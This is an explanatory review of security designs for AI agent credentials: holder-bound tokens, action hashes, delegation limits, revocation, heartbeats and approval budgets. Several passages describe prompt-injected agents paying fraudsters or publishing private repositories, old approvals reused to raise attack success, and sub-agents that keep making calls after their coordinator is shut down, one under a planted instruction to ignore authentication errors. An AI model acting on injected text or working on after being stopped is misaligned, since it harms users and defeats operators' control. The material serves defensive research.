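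*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents. It specifies gateways that let agents use a company's software. The keys it covers are the credentials that agents present, rather than the issuer's signing keys. It recommends keeping both the old and new keys valid during a rotation, so that operators can move agents across gradually. Each key should also have a stable, non-secret identifier, so that the logs can show which key an agent used.

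If gateways log the key identifier and token identifier for each call, investigators can list every call whose token was signed with a stolen key, then pick out the tokens that the issuer has no record of signing. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also suggest watching for tokens with retired key identifiers, which indicate either a faulty setup or an attempted attack.

OpenPort also requires revocation to take effect immediately, and recommends an emergency switch that cuts off all of one application's agents. Zhu and colleagues prefer tokens that the gateway looks up on the server, which makes immediate cut-off easier than with cached verification keys. The emergency switch is useful against a misbehaving agent or a leaked credential. It would not stop a thief who had an issuer's signing key, because the thief could name another application in the next token. To stop the thief, the gateway needs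 a switch that refuses every token signed with that key.

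## The case for tying a token to one holder and one action

A thief can use a stolen five-minute token because the gateway accepts it from anyone. The gateway can instead require proof that the caller controls a particular private key. A token that works only with this proof is called holder-bound, and a thief without the key can't use a copy. An issuer can also limit a token to one action, such as paying $500 to one account for one invoice, so that a thief can't use it to pay anyone else. Unlike a shorter lifetime, either measure can stop the first wrongful call.

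*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the kind of theft that holder-binding should prevent. In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools installed there to search for secrets. If those credentials had needed a key locked inside each machine's security chip, the thieves could not have used them from anywhere else, though they could still have tried to use them on the infected machines.

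### How an agent proves that it has the key

The usual method is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set out in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. DPoP works as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
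2. When it requests a token, it sends the issuer the public key and a message signed with the private key.
3. The issuer checks the signature and puts a hash of the public key in the token.
4. For every call, the agent's software signs a new message, called a proof, and sends it with the token.
5. The gateway verifies the proof and checks that its public key matches the hash in the token.

Decoded, the proof for the $500 payment might look like this, again with plain names in place of long values and web addresses:

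```
{ "typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "jwk": "the agent's public key" }

{
  "jti": "b40d77e2",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "example-payments-gateway",
  "iat": 1796472060,
  "ath": "hash of the access token",
  "nonce": "value supplied by the gateway"
}
```

The proof contains the request's method (htm) and address (htu), its own creation time and a unique identifier. A thief who has only the token could sign a proof with another key, but that key would not match the key hash in the token. The proof also contains a hash of the access token (ath), so if one agent holds tokens for two customers, a thief can't attach a proof made for the first customer's token to the second's.

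Tying a token to its holder helps most with refresh tokens, which last the longest. Under DPoP, if the agent's software has no login of its own with the issuer, the issuer must also tie the refresh token to the agent's key.

Tying a token to one holder only helps if the gateway checks that tie. Fett and colleagues expect that a gateway without DPoP support would accept a holder-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. A thief could then use the token there without proving possession of the holder's key.

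The private key also needs protection, because malware can copy both the key and the token if they are stored in files side by side. Ganesan's design, which doesn't yet have a full implementation, keeps the key in secure hardware controlled by a separate program that signs only for processes it launched. An intruder who takes over the agent can still get signatures while the agent is running, but can't copy the key.

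### How long a gateway must remember a proof

A thief could capture a proof and its token, for example from a gateway's logs, and resend both. The method and address would match, so the gateway needs to detect proofs it has already accepted. Fett and colleagues require gateways to accept proofs only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. A gateway can also store each proof's identifier for that period and refuse repeats.

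Suppose a gateway accepts proofs up to 60 seconds old and, because some clocks run fast, proofs dated up to 30 seconds in the future. A proof dated 12:01:00 then works from 12:00:30 to 12:02:00, so the gateway has to store its identifier for up to 90 seconds. If it deleted the identifier after 60 seconds, a proof first used at 12:00:30 would work again from 12:01:30. At 1,000 calls a second, the gateway would store at most 90,000 identifiers, or just under 3 megabytes if it keeps a 32-byte hash of each.

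Sharing the record of used proofs is harder than storing it. If four gateways serve the same address and each keeps its own record, a thief can present a used proof to the other three and make three more payments. The gateways need a common store that checks for an identifier and records it in a single step. Otherwise two gateways could check at the same moment, find nothing and both accept the proof. The store adds a network trip to each call, and if it fails, the gateways must either refuse calls or risk accepting repeats. Operators can avoid the store by always sending calls signed with the same key to the same gateway, provided they handle that gateway going down.

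Someone who controls the agent's machine can also prepare proofs with future dates. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who makes a batch of proofs on an office computer and uses them later from another machine, beyond the reach of the bank's audit controls. The gateway can prevent this by supplying a nonce, an unpredictable value that the agent must include in its proofs. If the first call lacks one, the gateway returns a 401 error with a nonce, and the agent tries again. Later replies can carry the next nonce, so the agent doesn't have to retry each time. Even without nonces, the prepared proofs work only until the access token expires, because each proof must contain a hash of the token and nobody can hash a token that doesn't exist yet.

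DPoP doesn't prevent a double payment when a client retries after a lost confirmation. Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof with a new identifier for every retry, so the server can't use the identifier to detect the repeated payment.

### Binding a token to the $500 payment

The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the payment details. Fett and colleagues left it out to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. This is a bigger gap for agents than for most software, because an MCP server normally receives every tool call at the same address by the same method. A proof for paying the supplier therefore covers the same method and address as one for paying a fraudster.

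An issuer can close the gap by putting a hash of the whole action in the token. The action first needs a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it down, because software may otherwise order the fields differently or add spaces and so produce a different hash. The payment might become:

```
{"params":{"account":"12345678","amount":"500.00",
"currency":"USD","invoice":"INV-4471"},
"target":"example-payments-gateway","tool":"pay_invoice"}
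```

The line breaks are only for display. The issuer computes the SHA-256 hash of this text and signs it as part of the token. When the call arrives, the gateway writes the actual request in the same form, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If someone changes the last digit of the account from 8 to 9, on average 128 of the hash's 256 bits change, and the gateway refuses the call.

| Request that arrives with the token | Does the hash match? | Result |
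|---|---|---|
| The approved payment | Yes | The gateway allows it |
| The same payment to another account | No | The gateway refuses it |
| The same payment with its fields in another order | Yes, once in canonical form | The gateway allows it |
| The same payment a second time | Yes | Allowed, unless the gateway remembers used tokens |
| The approved payment, but the bank looks up the account from a supplier's name and that record has changed | Yes, if the hash covers only the name | The money goes to the new account |

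A hash of the payment details protects only the details it covers, so it has to include everything that affects where the money goes. It also can't express a limit such as "up to $500", because $499 and $500 produce different hashes. It therefore suits a payment whose details are already fixed, but not a shopping task in which the agent has yet to find the price.

### Three designs from 2026

Two of the designs are Internet-Drafts, proposals that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A draft is valid for at most six months and counts only as work in progress, whereas the IETF has published DPoP as a proposed standard.

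*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) combines a key check with a hash of the tool, its parameters and its target. Version 03 dates from July 2026 and expires on 20 January 2027. Each transaction gets its own token, which should last only seconds. A gateway that enforces the hash must refuse any token without one, so an attacker can't avoid the check by leaving the hash out.

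Coetzee ranks a mismatch between the issuer's and the gateway's canonical forms as the most likely serious risk. For example, a request might list the account field twice, first with the supplier's number and then with a fraudster's. If the issuer's software hashes the first value and the bank acts on the second, the hash matches and the fraudster gets the money. SPT-Txn therefore rejects repeated fields, requires money amounts to be text rather than numbers, and has the issuer and gateway use the same canonicalisation code.

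*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) adds a record of what the user saw. The user's phone displays the action. If the user approves it, a key in the phone's secure hardware signs a hash of the action and a hash of the displayed text. A third hash can cover the full request, including the body, which DPoP leaves out. The gateway recomputes all of these hashes from the action it is about to carry out. Each token works once and should expire within 120 seconds. Version 02 of *OASNT* dates from August 2026 and expires on 16 February 2027.

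Under OASNT, a gateway records a token's identifier as used only after every other check has passed. If it recorded the identifier on arrival, an attacker who saw the token in transit could block it by sending a damaged copy first. The gateway would reject the copy but mark the identifier as used, and then refuse the real token.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, go further and never give the agent a reusable credential at all. A separate service, the custodian, keeps the user's API key or token in encrypted form:

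1. The agent proposes an exact operation to the custodian.
2. The custodian adds a random value that works only once and sends both to the user's device.
3. The user reads the operation and approves it with a passkey. The device signs a hash that covers both the operation and the random value, and releases the key that decrypts the stored credential.
4. The custodian checks the signature, makes the call itself and returns only the result to the agent.

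A misled agent can still propose a bad payment, but it has no credential to leak. Yu and colleagues measured 1.21 milliseconds for a complete call, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for a direct one. They used a software imitation of the passkey device, so the figure excludes the time a person takes to read and approve. The design also moves the risk of a leak to the custodian, which holds the decrypted credential in memory during each call. An intruder in the custodian's system could copy the credential unless special hardware protects the memory.

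### Passing on less authority

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. If each handover needs a new token from the issuer, the issuer's speed and uptime limit the whole chain. Alternatively, the system can let a token's holder add restrictions to it and pass it on without contacting anyone else.

Birgisson and colleagues introduced this idea in 2014 with tokens called macaroons. They use HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the key can compute. If K is the issuer's secret key, a macaroon with two restrictions has the final signature s2:

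```
s0 = HMAC(K, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "tool = pay_invoice")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 500")
```

An agent with s1 can add the limit on the amount, compute s2 and pass that on. The next agent can add further limits but can't remove this one, because it can't work back from s2 to s1. The gateway starts from K and recomputes the chain. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out that every gateway therefore needs K, so every gateway could also forge tokens.

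Newer designs replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes that each holder sign the next token with its own key and include a hash of the previous one. The gateway checks every link and confirms that no token permits more than the one before it. To do this, it needs only the original issuer's verification key and no network connection. If a token restricts any of a tool's arguments, the gateway must refuse every argument the token doesn't name. This Internet-Draft dates from March 2026, and that version expired on 17 September.

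Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol works in a similar way, and he gives an example with two steps:

1. A user's system signs a 30-minute token that lets a coordinating agent search and send email, with a budget of 500 cents.
2. The coordinating agent adds a signed block that passes on search only, with a budget of 100 cents, to a research agent.

The research agent can now call the search tool. If it tries to send an email, the gateway rejects the request. If it adds a block that restores email or raises the budget to 200 cents, the chain fails verification.

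Giving each token a narrower limit doesn't cap total spending. Under a $5 approval, the coordinating agent could give ten research agents tokens for $1 each, and every token would pass its check even though together they allow $10. Prakash leaves tracking the running total to other software.

Prakash also ran 600 attacks against the protocol, 100 in each of six categories, and the protocol rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped 400. The 200 they missed broke two rules that ordinary tokens don't have, a limit on the number of handovers and a requirement to state a reason for each. The tests are good evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but weaker evidence that it would stop real attackers, who could still replay a token before it expires or misuse a tool within its permitted scope.

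### Signing the user's messages

In the schemes described so far, the agent's side or the user's device signs for an action. But in a shared chat, the agent may not know whose instructions it is following. In *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), the user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use value and the time, and the gateway accepts it for 300 seconds by default. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway applies the permissions of the user who sent that message, regardless of any claims in the text the agent reads.

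Kodathala tested 15 AI models on eight attacks adapted from a study of live agents. Among the fully tested models, one refused all eight attacks and the weakest refused three. No attack succeeded with the gateway in place, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the test treated the attacker as an ordinary user and reserved the dangerous tools for the owner.

The same study's comparison of three designs on nine cases is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four, and a version with only delegation tokens blocked none. The argument checks missed five cases in which somebody posed as the owner and asked for something the owner was allowed to do, because the arguments contained no sign of the attack. Kodathala built the two simpler versions to resemble other systems, including Prakash's, so the result shows what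 each component contributes but doesn't test those systems themselves.

The signatures made no difference in a third test, which used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents. In this test, the malicious text reached an agent that was already working for the rightful user. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but only because it had a list of approved payees. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. That drop came from a single payment, so the test was too small to give a reliable rate.

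### When the rightful holder asks for the wrong thing

The AgentDojo result illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that possession of a key shows which program is calling but not whether the user wanted the action. An agent that believes a false notice about a supplier's bank details still has its own key and can sign a valid proof. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for somebody who has no right to it. This happened in one of Ganesan's incidents in 2025, when a malicious post in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Tying the agent's token to its key would not have helped, since the agent was the rightful holder.

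Binding the token to an action helps only if the agent goes wrong after the issuer has signed. If the agent gets a token to pay the supplier, then reads the false notice and tries to pay the fraudster, the hash won't match and the gateway will refuse the payment. But an agent normally reads an invoice before it asks to pay it, so the hash would cover the fraudster's account from the start. Coetzee argues that a manipulated agent's token is useless for the hijacked action, but this is true only until the agent asks for another one. The draft says that it can't stop an agent from doing harm that somebody has authorised.

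The best reply is to have a person approve the exact action on a device the agent doesn't control, as OASNT and SUDP do. The agent can still request a payment to the fraudster's account, but it can't hide the account number from the user. The user may not notice, though, because few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. A warning that the account differs from last month's would probably help more than the number. OASNT's displayed text contains only the type of action and its parameters, so the warning would have to be one of those. Yu and colleagues accept that their system will carry out a dangerous operation if the user approves it.

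Approval also takes time. If a person needs 15 seconds to read a payment, they add about 20,000 times the delay that SUDP's software adds. If the user is available for eight hours a day and the agent proposes payments around the clock, a payment waits more than five hours on average. Yu and colleagues allow one signature to cover a list of operations, so the user could approve many bills at once, though people tend to read the twentieth item less carefully than the first. Their design also allows standing approvals for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. A misled agent can use those without asking the user, so they shouldn't cover anything that moves money.

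Even a careful approval can go out of date. For example, the company might block the supplier a minute later, and checking the key and the hash would not reveal the change.

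## The case for revoking tokens before they expire

A blocked supplier is one reason to revoke a valid token early. Other reasons are that a user withdraws consent or an operator discovers that an agent is misbehaving. Supporters of revocation find it unacceptable to wait for expiry in such cases, because further harm is avoidable once somebody knows the agent is causing it.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software and then begins to introduce security flaws. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the sub-agents' tokens last an hour, so they keep publishing faulty code. In a small test, five worker agents made another 175 tool calls in the 45 seconds after Deochake stopped their coordinator. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 before their tokens expired.

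An agent can keep working after it is told to stop. Deochake also gave a worker a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With only the safeguards in the agent's own software, the worker made 20 calls after the shutdown. When the tools checked whether the worker's authority had ended, all ten calls it tried after the shutdown failed.

Automatic detection can make revocation fast, but it can also cut off legitimate agents. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports tests of a gateway that plants decoy credentials and revokes the access of any agent that uses one. In one test, three attacking agents used a decoy 39 to 59 seconds after the gateway served it. The gateway cut them off at once and refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy instead, and the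 gateway revoked its access too.

### Five mechanisms compared

According to *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may act for a person or organisation, the gateway needs either a live status check or a recent signed statement of the token's status. There are five main ways to get this information to the gateway:

| Mechanism | Delay when the network works | Load | If the gateway is cut off |
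|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup at each call | None once the issuer records the change | One round trip per call | It must refuse every call or accept calls unchecked |
| Published status list | Up to one refresh interval | The whole list at each refresh | Its list goes out of date |
| Pushed security event | The time one message takes | One message per gateway for each revocation | It misses the event, perhaps without any sign of a problem |
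| Polling a log of changes | Up to one polling interval | One request per interval, usually with nothing new | Its copy of the log goes out of date |
| Heartbeats | Up to 40 seconds at Deochake's suggested settings | 168 bytes per agent every 10 seconds | The agents' authority still ends on time |

Looking up a token's status at every call makes revocation take effect soonest, but puts the most load on the issuer. If 10,000 agents each make two calls a second, the issuer has to answer 20,000 lookups a second, compared with 33 renewals a second for five-minute tokens. Reusing stored answers reduces that load, and *Provable Authority* bases their maximum age partly on the risk of the transaction. For example, a gateway might accept a ten-minute-old answer for reading a calendar but require a live one for a payment.

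Delays add up when an answer passes through several caches. If three caches each keep it for a minute, the gateway may act on information that is three minutes old. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, therefore recommends that each answer include its source and the time it was observed.

Pushed events use little traffic, but something has to trigger them. The technology vendor Everywan lists five triggers for Microsoft's version: a deleted or disabled account, a changed password, newly enabled multi-factor authentication, an administrator revoking all the user's refresh tokens, and a high risk rating for the user. None of them directly indicates malware on the user's computer, although an infection might raise the risk rating.

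Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, compared ten simplified models of revocation mechanisms on the same simulated traffic to 1,000 gateways. In one comparison, an operator blocked revocation messages to 20% of the gateways. With pushed events alone, the revocation never reached those gateways. Polling a log every ten seconds reached all of them with 6 messages per gateway, but each gateway accepted an average of 51 calls under revoked authority. Pushing events and adding a separate repair path for gateways to recover missed events reduced that average to 0.9 calls, with 8 messages per gateway.

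When the operator blocked messages to half of the gateways, the combined method needed 9.5 messages per gateway. The team reported this as a failure because it had set a limit of 8.1 in advance. An operator might reasonably disagree, since the combined method needed only 3.5 more messages than polling and prevented about 49 wrongful calls per gateway.

### How heartbeats end authority

With the other four mechanisms, information about a revocation has to reach the gateway. Deochake's heartbeats avoid this by making authority end unless the parent agent, which started the sub-agents, keeps renewing it:

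1. Every ten seconds, the parent agent signs a short message, the heartbeat, that contains the current time slot.
2. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to its call and signs it with its own key, together with a random value from the gateway.
3. The gateway checks both signatures with keys it already has, and refuses a heartbeat more than three time slots old.
4. To revoke the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent, and no new heartbeats arrive.

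A heartbeat from 12:00:00 works until 12:00:40. If the operator stops the parent just after that heartbeat, the sub-agents have almost 40 seconds left. If the operator stops it just before the next one is due at 12:00:10, they have about 30. Deochake's general limit is

```
W <= Wmax + h + e
```

where Wmax is the permitted age of a heartbeat, h is the interval between heartbeats and e is the largest difference between the clocks. With values of 30, 10 and 1 seconds, authority ends within 41 seconds. In a test with four levels of agents, stopping the one at the top cut off all 48 others within the 20-second limit for that test's settings.

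Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement on OAuth. That comparison assumes hour-long tokens that gateways never look up. The improvement over five-minute tokens is 7.5-fold. When the issuer is reachable, looking up the token at each call is faster than using heartbeats.

Missing heartbeats can also cut off honest agents. If none arrive for 40 seconds, a whole group of agents stops, even if the parent has only crashed. Occasional losses matter much less. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, gateways wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. The parent can sign some heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, but those could keep sub-agents working after the operator stops the parent.

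A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator then has to reach every gateway to replace the key. Revoking a single sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats may not work either, because all of the parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat and the excluded one could get a copy from another.

### How withdrawal reaches delegated agents

When agents pass authority to one another, withdrawing one delegation shouldn't always stop the agent that received it. Suppose a planning agent and a billing agent both authorise a payments agent. If the planning agent withdraws its delegation, the payments agent may still have work to do for the billing agent.

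Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for this. Let G be the network of delegations, and let reach(G) be the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken chain of delegations. The agents that should lose authority are

```
T = reach(G) - reach(G without the withdrawn delegations)
```

An agent therefore loses authority only if every chain leading to it used a withdrawn delegation. Simpler methods can get this wrong in three ways:

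| Delegations withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Simpler method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planning agent's, while the billing agent's remains | Nobody | Stop the payments agent and everything below it | Two agents stop although the billing agent still authorises them |
| The planning agent's, when it was the only one and the receipts agent belongs to another company | The payments and receipts agents | Stop only agents in the planning agent's company | The receipts agent continues |
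| The planning and billing agents' at the same time | The payments and receipts agents | Work out each withdrawal separately and combine the results | Both agents continue |

In VERA, companies sign every delegation and revocation, so a gateway can check the result without asking a central service. For a network of 2,000 agents, the check takes about half a second and happens once per revocation rather than at every call.

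Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. They withdrew 320 delegations from agents that had another source of authority. Each time, VERA kept the agent authorised, whereas stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation cut the agent off.

VERA's perfect score follows from the definition, so the more useful result is that agents share authority often enough for the rule to matter, although the team designed the workflows itself. In the team's sample of LangGraph applications by other developers, 8 of the 18 networks without loops contained an agent with more than one source of authority.

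The rule assumes that one source of authority is enough. A company that requires approval from both the planning and billing agents would need a different rule. The rule also works better for withdrawing a request than for stopping a dangerous agent. If the planning agent withdraws because the payments agent is sending money to a fraudster, VERA still lets the payments agent work for the billing agent, so the operator has to revoke the payments agent directly.

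An agent may also have queued work before the withdrawal. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that an operator can cancel a task, revoke its token and see the program exit while a queued job still runs elsewhere. A shared agent may continue under its other authority only after an explicit switch, so that old jobs can't continue under that authority unnoticed. Their protocol reports whether the old authority is closed, still open or indeterminate, and never treats a timeout as proof that it is closed.

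### Six stages from decision to effect

VERA determines which agents should lose authority but leaves the delivery of that decision to other software. Liu, Yu and Zhang study delivery, and ask when an operator can say that a revocation is complete. In their system, the issuer's side sends a signed event to receivers, and each receiver passes it on to several gateways. They distinguish six stages:

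| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1, queued | The sending service has stored a signed event for delivery |
| C2, transport acknowledged | Each receiver has confirmed that the event arrived |
| C3, persisted | Each receiver has verified the event and stored it durably |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway that might accept the authority has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
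| C5, effect prevented | No action under the revoked authority has taken effect through any of those gateways during a set period |

A revocation counts as complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has enforced it and no effect has occurred during the set period. Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that nobody can establish this from the first four stages alone. Consider two cases with identical records up to C3:

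- In the first, every gateway installs the refusal and blocks the agent's calls.
- In the second, the connection between a receiver and one gateway fails. That gateway still accepts the old authority, and a payment goes through.

An observer who sees only the first four stages has the same evidence in both cases and must give the same verdict. A verdict of "complete" would be wrong in the second case, and "not complete" would leave the first unconfirmed.

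The proof assumes that a gateway keeps accepting a token until it receives the event. If gateways instead refuse tokens without a recent heartbeat, the operator can stop the heartbeats and wait 40 seconds, provided the clocks agree and nobody has stolen the parent's key.

### The 16-host experiment

Liu, Yu and Zhang reproduced the second case on 16 rented cloud machines. Two receivers were responsible for four gateways each. When a user's session ended, Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent both receivers a signed event. The team then sent 225 calls through the gateways, each of which would create a file or database record if it succeeded.

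The team created the fault with a firewall rule that blocked only the second receiver's connections to its gateways' control addresses. That receiver could still accept the revocation, store it and report success to Keycloak, and the gateways could still accept calls from agents.

With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls. During the fault, 112 calls got through and took effect. When the team removed the fault, the gateways again refused every call. The team ran 30 rounds, then repeated them on another 16 machines, and got the same counts each time.

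The proportion, 49.78%, follows from the test's set-up. The test assigned 225 calls to the eight gateways in turn, so seven gateways received 28 calls and one received 29. The second receiver's four gateways received 28 each, a total of 112 of the 225 calls, or 49.78%. If that receiver had been responsible for two gateways, the figure would have been 24.9%.

The figure therefore measures the effect of this fault, not how often such faults happen in practice. The 60 identical rounds show that the test is repeatable, but they aren't independent observations of real systems. The experiment still adds to the proof by showing that existing identity software can report a successful delivery while half of the gateways remain open.

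### A live agent after revocation

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, but a real agent might give up or try something else when a tool refuses a call. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore ran an existing test agent, MCPMarkAgent, on ten file and database tasks, using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini model. After the agent's first tool call finished, they revoked the agent's authority and waited for both receivers to confirm the event. They then returned the result of the first call and let the agent continue.

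| Result in 20 runs | Full enforcement | Revocation stored, but not enforced at the gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The important difference is that full enforcement allowed no changes, while partial delivery allowed 145. The totals of 31 and 344 don't measure how many calls enforcement prevents, because an agent often stops early after a refusal and finds more to do when its calls succeed.

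The model completed only 4 of the study's 60 task runs correctly, so the study is evidence about attempted calls rather than useful work. In two of the runs under partial delivery, the model made no later calls, and in another two it made calls that changed nothing. Newer models can work for longer without help and might do more damage, but the experiment didn't test that.

Liu, Yu and Zhang also built a monitor that reports a revocation as complete, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. If an action takes effect before a gateway's receipt arrives, it still counts as a violation after the receipt arrives. The monitor made no mistakes in eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave seven false reports, and relying on gateway receipts gave five. The team used the same cases to test its software,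 so they don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

The team also expected a risk-aware schedule to reduce two measures of harm by at least 30% compared with a uniform schedule, but on recorded agent tasks the risk-aware schedule did slightly worse on both. The main experiment covered only one cloud region, one version of Keycloak and one kind of fault, and it used gateways that the team wrote itself. The monitor can't detect an action through an unregistered gateway or rule out effects after its observation period ends.

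### When a gateway is unreachable

A gateway that nobody can reach can't receive revocation messages, so it has to either refuse every call it can't check, which stops honest agents, or accept calls that may come from revoked ones. If a lookup service works 99.9% of the time, refusing calls during its outages stops agents for about 43 minutes a month.

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Let q be the share of calls that come from revoked agents, H the harm from accepting one of these calls and C the cost of refusing an honest call. Refusing is better when

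```
q × H > (1 - q) × C
```

If one call in 10,000 comes from a revoked agent, refusing calls that might be from one is justified only when wrongly accepting a call does about 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Wrongly accepting a calendar lookup rarely does that much harm. Wrongly accepting a request to delete a customer database might, since refusing a legitimate request does little harm if the agent can try again a few minutes later, as it usually can.

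A thief with a revoked token may cause the status service outage, so q may be much higher during the outage. But if the gateway refuses calls during outages, anyone who can block the status service can stop the company's agents.

Deochake argues for refusing by default where a rogue agent could cause irreversible harm. Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest that important workflows could pause new tool calls until the gateways return receipts, but they don't choose a general policy. It is probably sensible to set the rule for each operation, so that an outage delays payments and deletions but agents can still read calendars.

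### How a short lifetime limits a missed revocation

A short token lifetime limits the damage from a missed revocation, since tokens still expire during an outage. Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest a budget of r(L + d) calls, where r is the number of calls per second, L the token's lifetime and d the delay in delivering the revocation. At two calls a second with a ten-second delay, five-minute tokens allow at most 620 calls, compared with 7,220 for hour-long tokens. The limit holds only if the issuer also stops renewing the agent's tokens.

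Expiry also gives the operator a time by which old tokens must have stopped working, even at gateways that never returned a receipt. With five-minute tokens and a one-minute allowance for clock differences, that time is six minutes after the issuer signs the last old token.

Short lifetimes also make revocation easier, because a gateway can delete its record of a revoked token once the token expires. If operators revoke 100 tokens an hour, a gateway has to store at most about 8 records at a time for five-minute tokens, compared with 2,400 for tokens that last 24 hours. This doesn't help with access that has no expiry date.

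### Stolen Claude sessions and standing access to Google

In August 2026, Anthropic began signing some users out of Claude, its AI assistant, because malware had copied their session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a browser logged in. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the company's notice to the affected users. A stolen cookie works like a bearer token, and two-factor authentication doesn't help because the user has already passed it.

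Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It told users to remove the malware before changing their passwords. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that on an infected computer the next login creates a new cookie for the thief to copy.

Despertar Matinal's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026), a repost of a VentureBeat analysis, reports that some hijacked Claude accounts had standing access to corporate Gmail and Google Drive through grants that no IT administrator could revoke. A thief with the Claude session could use such a grant without stealing a Google password. Ending the session cuts off that thief, but if the grant remains, anyone who steals a later session can use it.

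The thieves could reach company email, but they may not have read it. The part of Anthropic's notice that Search Engine Journal reproduces describes thieves using up customers' Claude allowances and doesn't mention Google data. Even so, an employer that learns of such a theft needs to be able to withdraw the grant without waiting for the employee or Anthropic to act.

Even the account's owner may have to revoke access in more than one place. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions* gives instructions for signing out of every browser, phone and desktop app at once, and separate instructions for removing the authorisation tokens of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

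## The case for recording how often each approval has been used

Expiry, binding and revocation all control tokens, but the user approves a payment, and an issuer can sign several tokens for that approval. Single-use tokens therefore don't stop the agent from paying the $500 invoice twice when the bank's confirmation gets lost. The issuer still has the user's approval on file, so it signs a second token, and the gateway accepts that token because it hasn't seen the identifier before.

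The agent used the approval twice, with a different token each time. Xu and colleagues argue that preventing this semantic replay requires a lasting record of each approval and its uses, regardless of which tokens the issuer signs for it.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents buy things with signed permissions called mandates. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out that the specification did not require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used. They introduced a shared record of the random value in each mandate. In simulations, it stopped every replayed mandate and added about 3.8 milliseconds of delay at 10,000 transactions a second. But a second mandate for the same purchase would have a new random value, so this record would let it through.

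### What counts as one approval

To count the uses of an approval, software has to recognise the approval when it comes back under a new token. Xu and colleagues define it in their system, CapLease, like this:

```
approval = (action, confirmation, budget)
action   = (user, operation, full arguments, target)
```

The confirmation is an identifier for the moment the user said yes. The budget is the number of times the agent may carry out the action, which is one for the $500 payment.

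The definition leaves out the token, the session and the agent that makes the call. CapLease stores the session and the agent separately and uses them to restrict who may act on the approval. If the agent crashes and restarts in a new session, or hands the payment to a sub-agent, the approval stays the same and its use count continues.

Each confirmation creates a new approval, which distinguishes payments that otherwise look identical, such as $500 to the same supplier this month and next. The software that collects confirmations therefore has to detect when the same click arrives more than once. If a slow connection sends a click twice and each copy gets its own identifier, the user's single decision creates two approvals.

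Xu and colleagues set three limits for each approval:

```
uses issued      <= budget
uses admitted    <= budget
effects produced <= budget
```

The issuer must not make more uses available than the user approved, the gateway must not let more calls start, and the bank must not carry out more payments. These limits are separate because either of the last two can be exceeded even when the one before it is not. For example, two sub-agents might both start a payment with the same permitted use, or the gateway might admit one payment that the bank carries out twice.

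Many agents have no such budget. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and found that harmless interactions could build up approvals that lasted across tasks and sessions. In tests with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, reusing these old approvals raised the success rate of attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average. The attacks carried out actions that would otherwise have needed the user's consent.

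### From issued to committed

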